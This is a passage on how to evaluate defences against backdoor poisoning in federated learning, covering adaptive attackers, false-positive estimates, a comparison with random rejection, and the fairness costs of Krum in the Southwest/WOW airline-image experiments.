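A fair test gives attackers the score, the calibration images and the threshold rule, and lets them coordinate. Evaluators can then repeat it with less informed attackers to measure how much secrecy helps. For each level of knowledge, they should try several attack strengths and report the most damaging result, since a detector may stop strong attacks but miss weaker ones that cause harm over many rounds.

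The detection rate alone can be misleading when attackers know the detector. If they can evade detection only by making their updates nearly harmless, the defence has succeeded even though it flags few of those updates. Evaluators therefore also need to measure accuracy on clean images and the success rate of backdoors.

Researchers also need a run without attackers to measure how often the server flags each honest client. Five such runs with 30 clients each, with the data divided afresh each time, would give 150 honest clients. Suppose clients are independent and each is either always or never flagged. If the true false-positive rate is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is then about 1.8 percentage points. More divisions of the data would reduce this error, but more rounds wouldn't.

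It is also useful to compare the rules with a server that rejects the same number of clients at random. The table does this for 30 clients, 12 of them attackers, where every rule rejects 18 clients. The rates for random rejection are averages, and its F1 is calculated from them.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Attackers among accepted clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 60% | 60% | 0.48 | 40% |
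| Percentile rule, attackers score highest | 75% | 50% | 0.60 | 25% |
| Percentile rule, best possible result | 100% | 33% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Percentile rule, attackers in the middle | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Random rejection achieves an F1 of 0.48 without using any information about the models, so an F1 of 0.60 is only 0.12 better than chance. If random rejection also gives similar accuracy and backdoor success, the nonconformity score adds little. In the worst case, the percentile rule does far more harm than random rejection.

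Finally, evaluators should report results separately for different groups of clients. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some correctly labelled Southwest images and found that Krum never selected any of them. In another experiment, they gave one honest client 588 extra photographs of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the global model classified WOW planes poorly. Without Krum, the model classified them better but learned the backdoor.

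Wang and colleagues measure this kind of unfairness by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest. If the model's accuracy ranges from 40% at one hospital to 80% at another, the ratio is 0.5, even if the average across 30 hospitals is close to 80%. Evaluators can report this ratio alongside each group's false-positive rate to see whether the detector rejects the clients whose data the model most needs.
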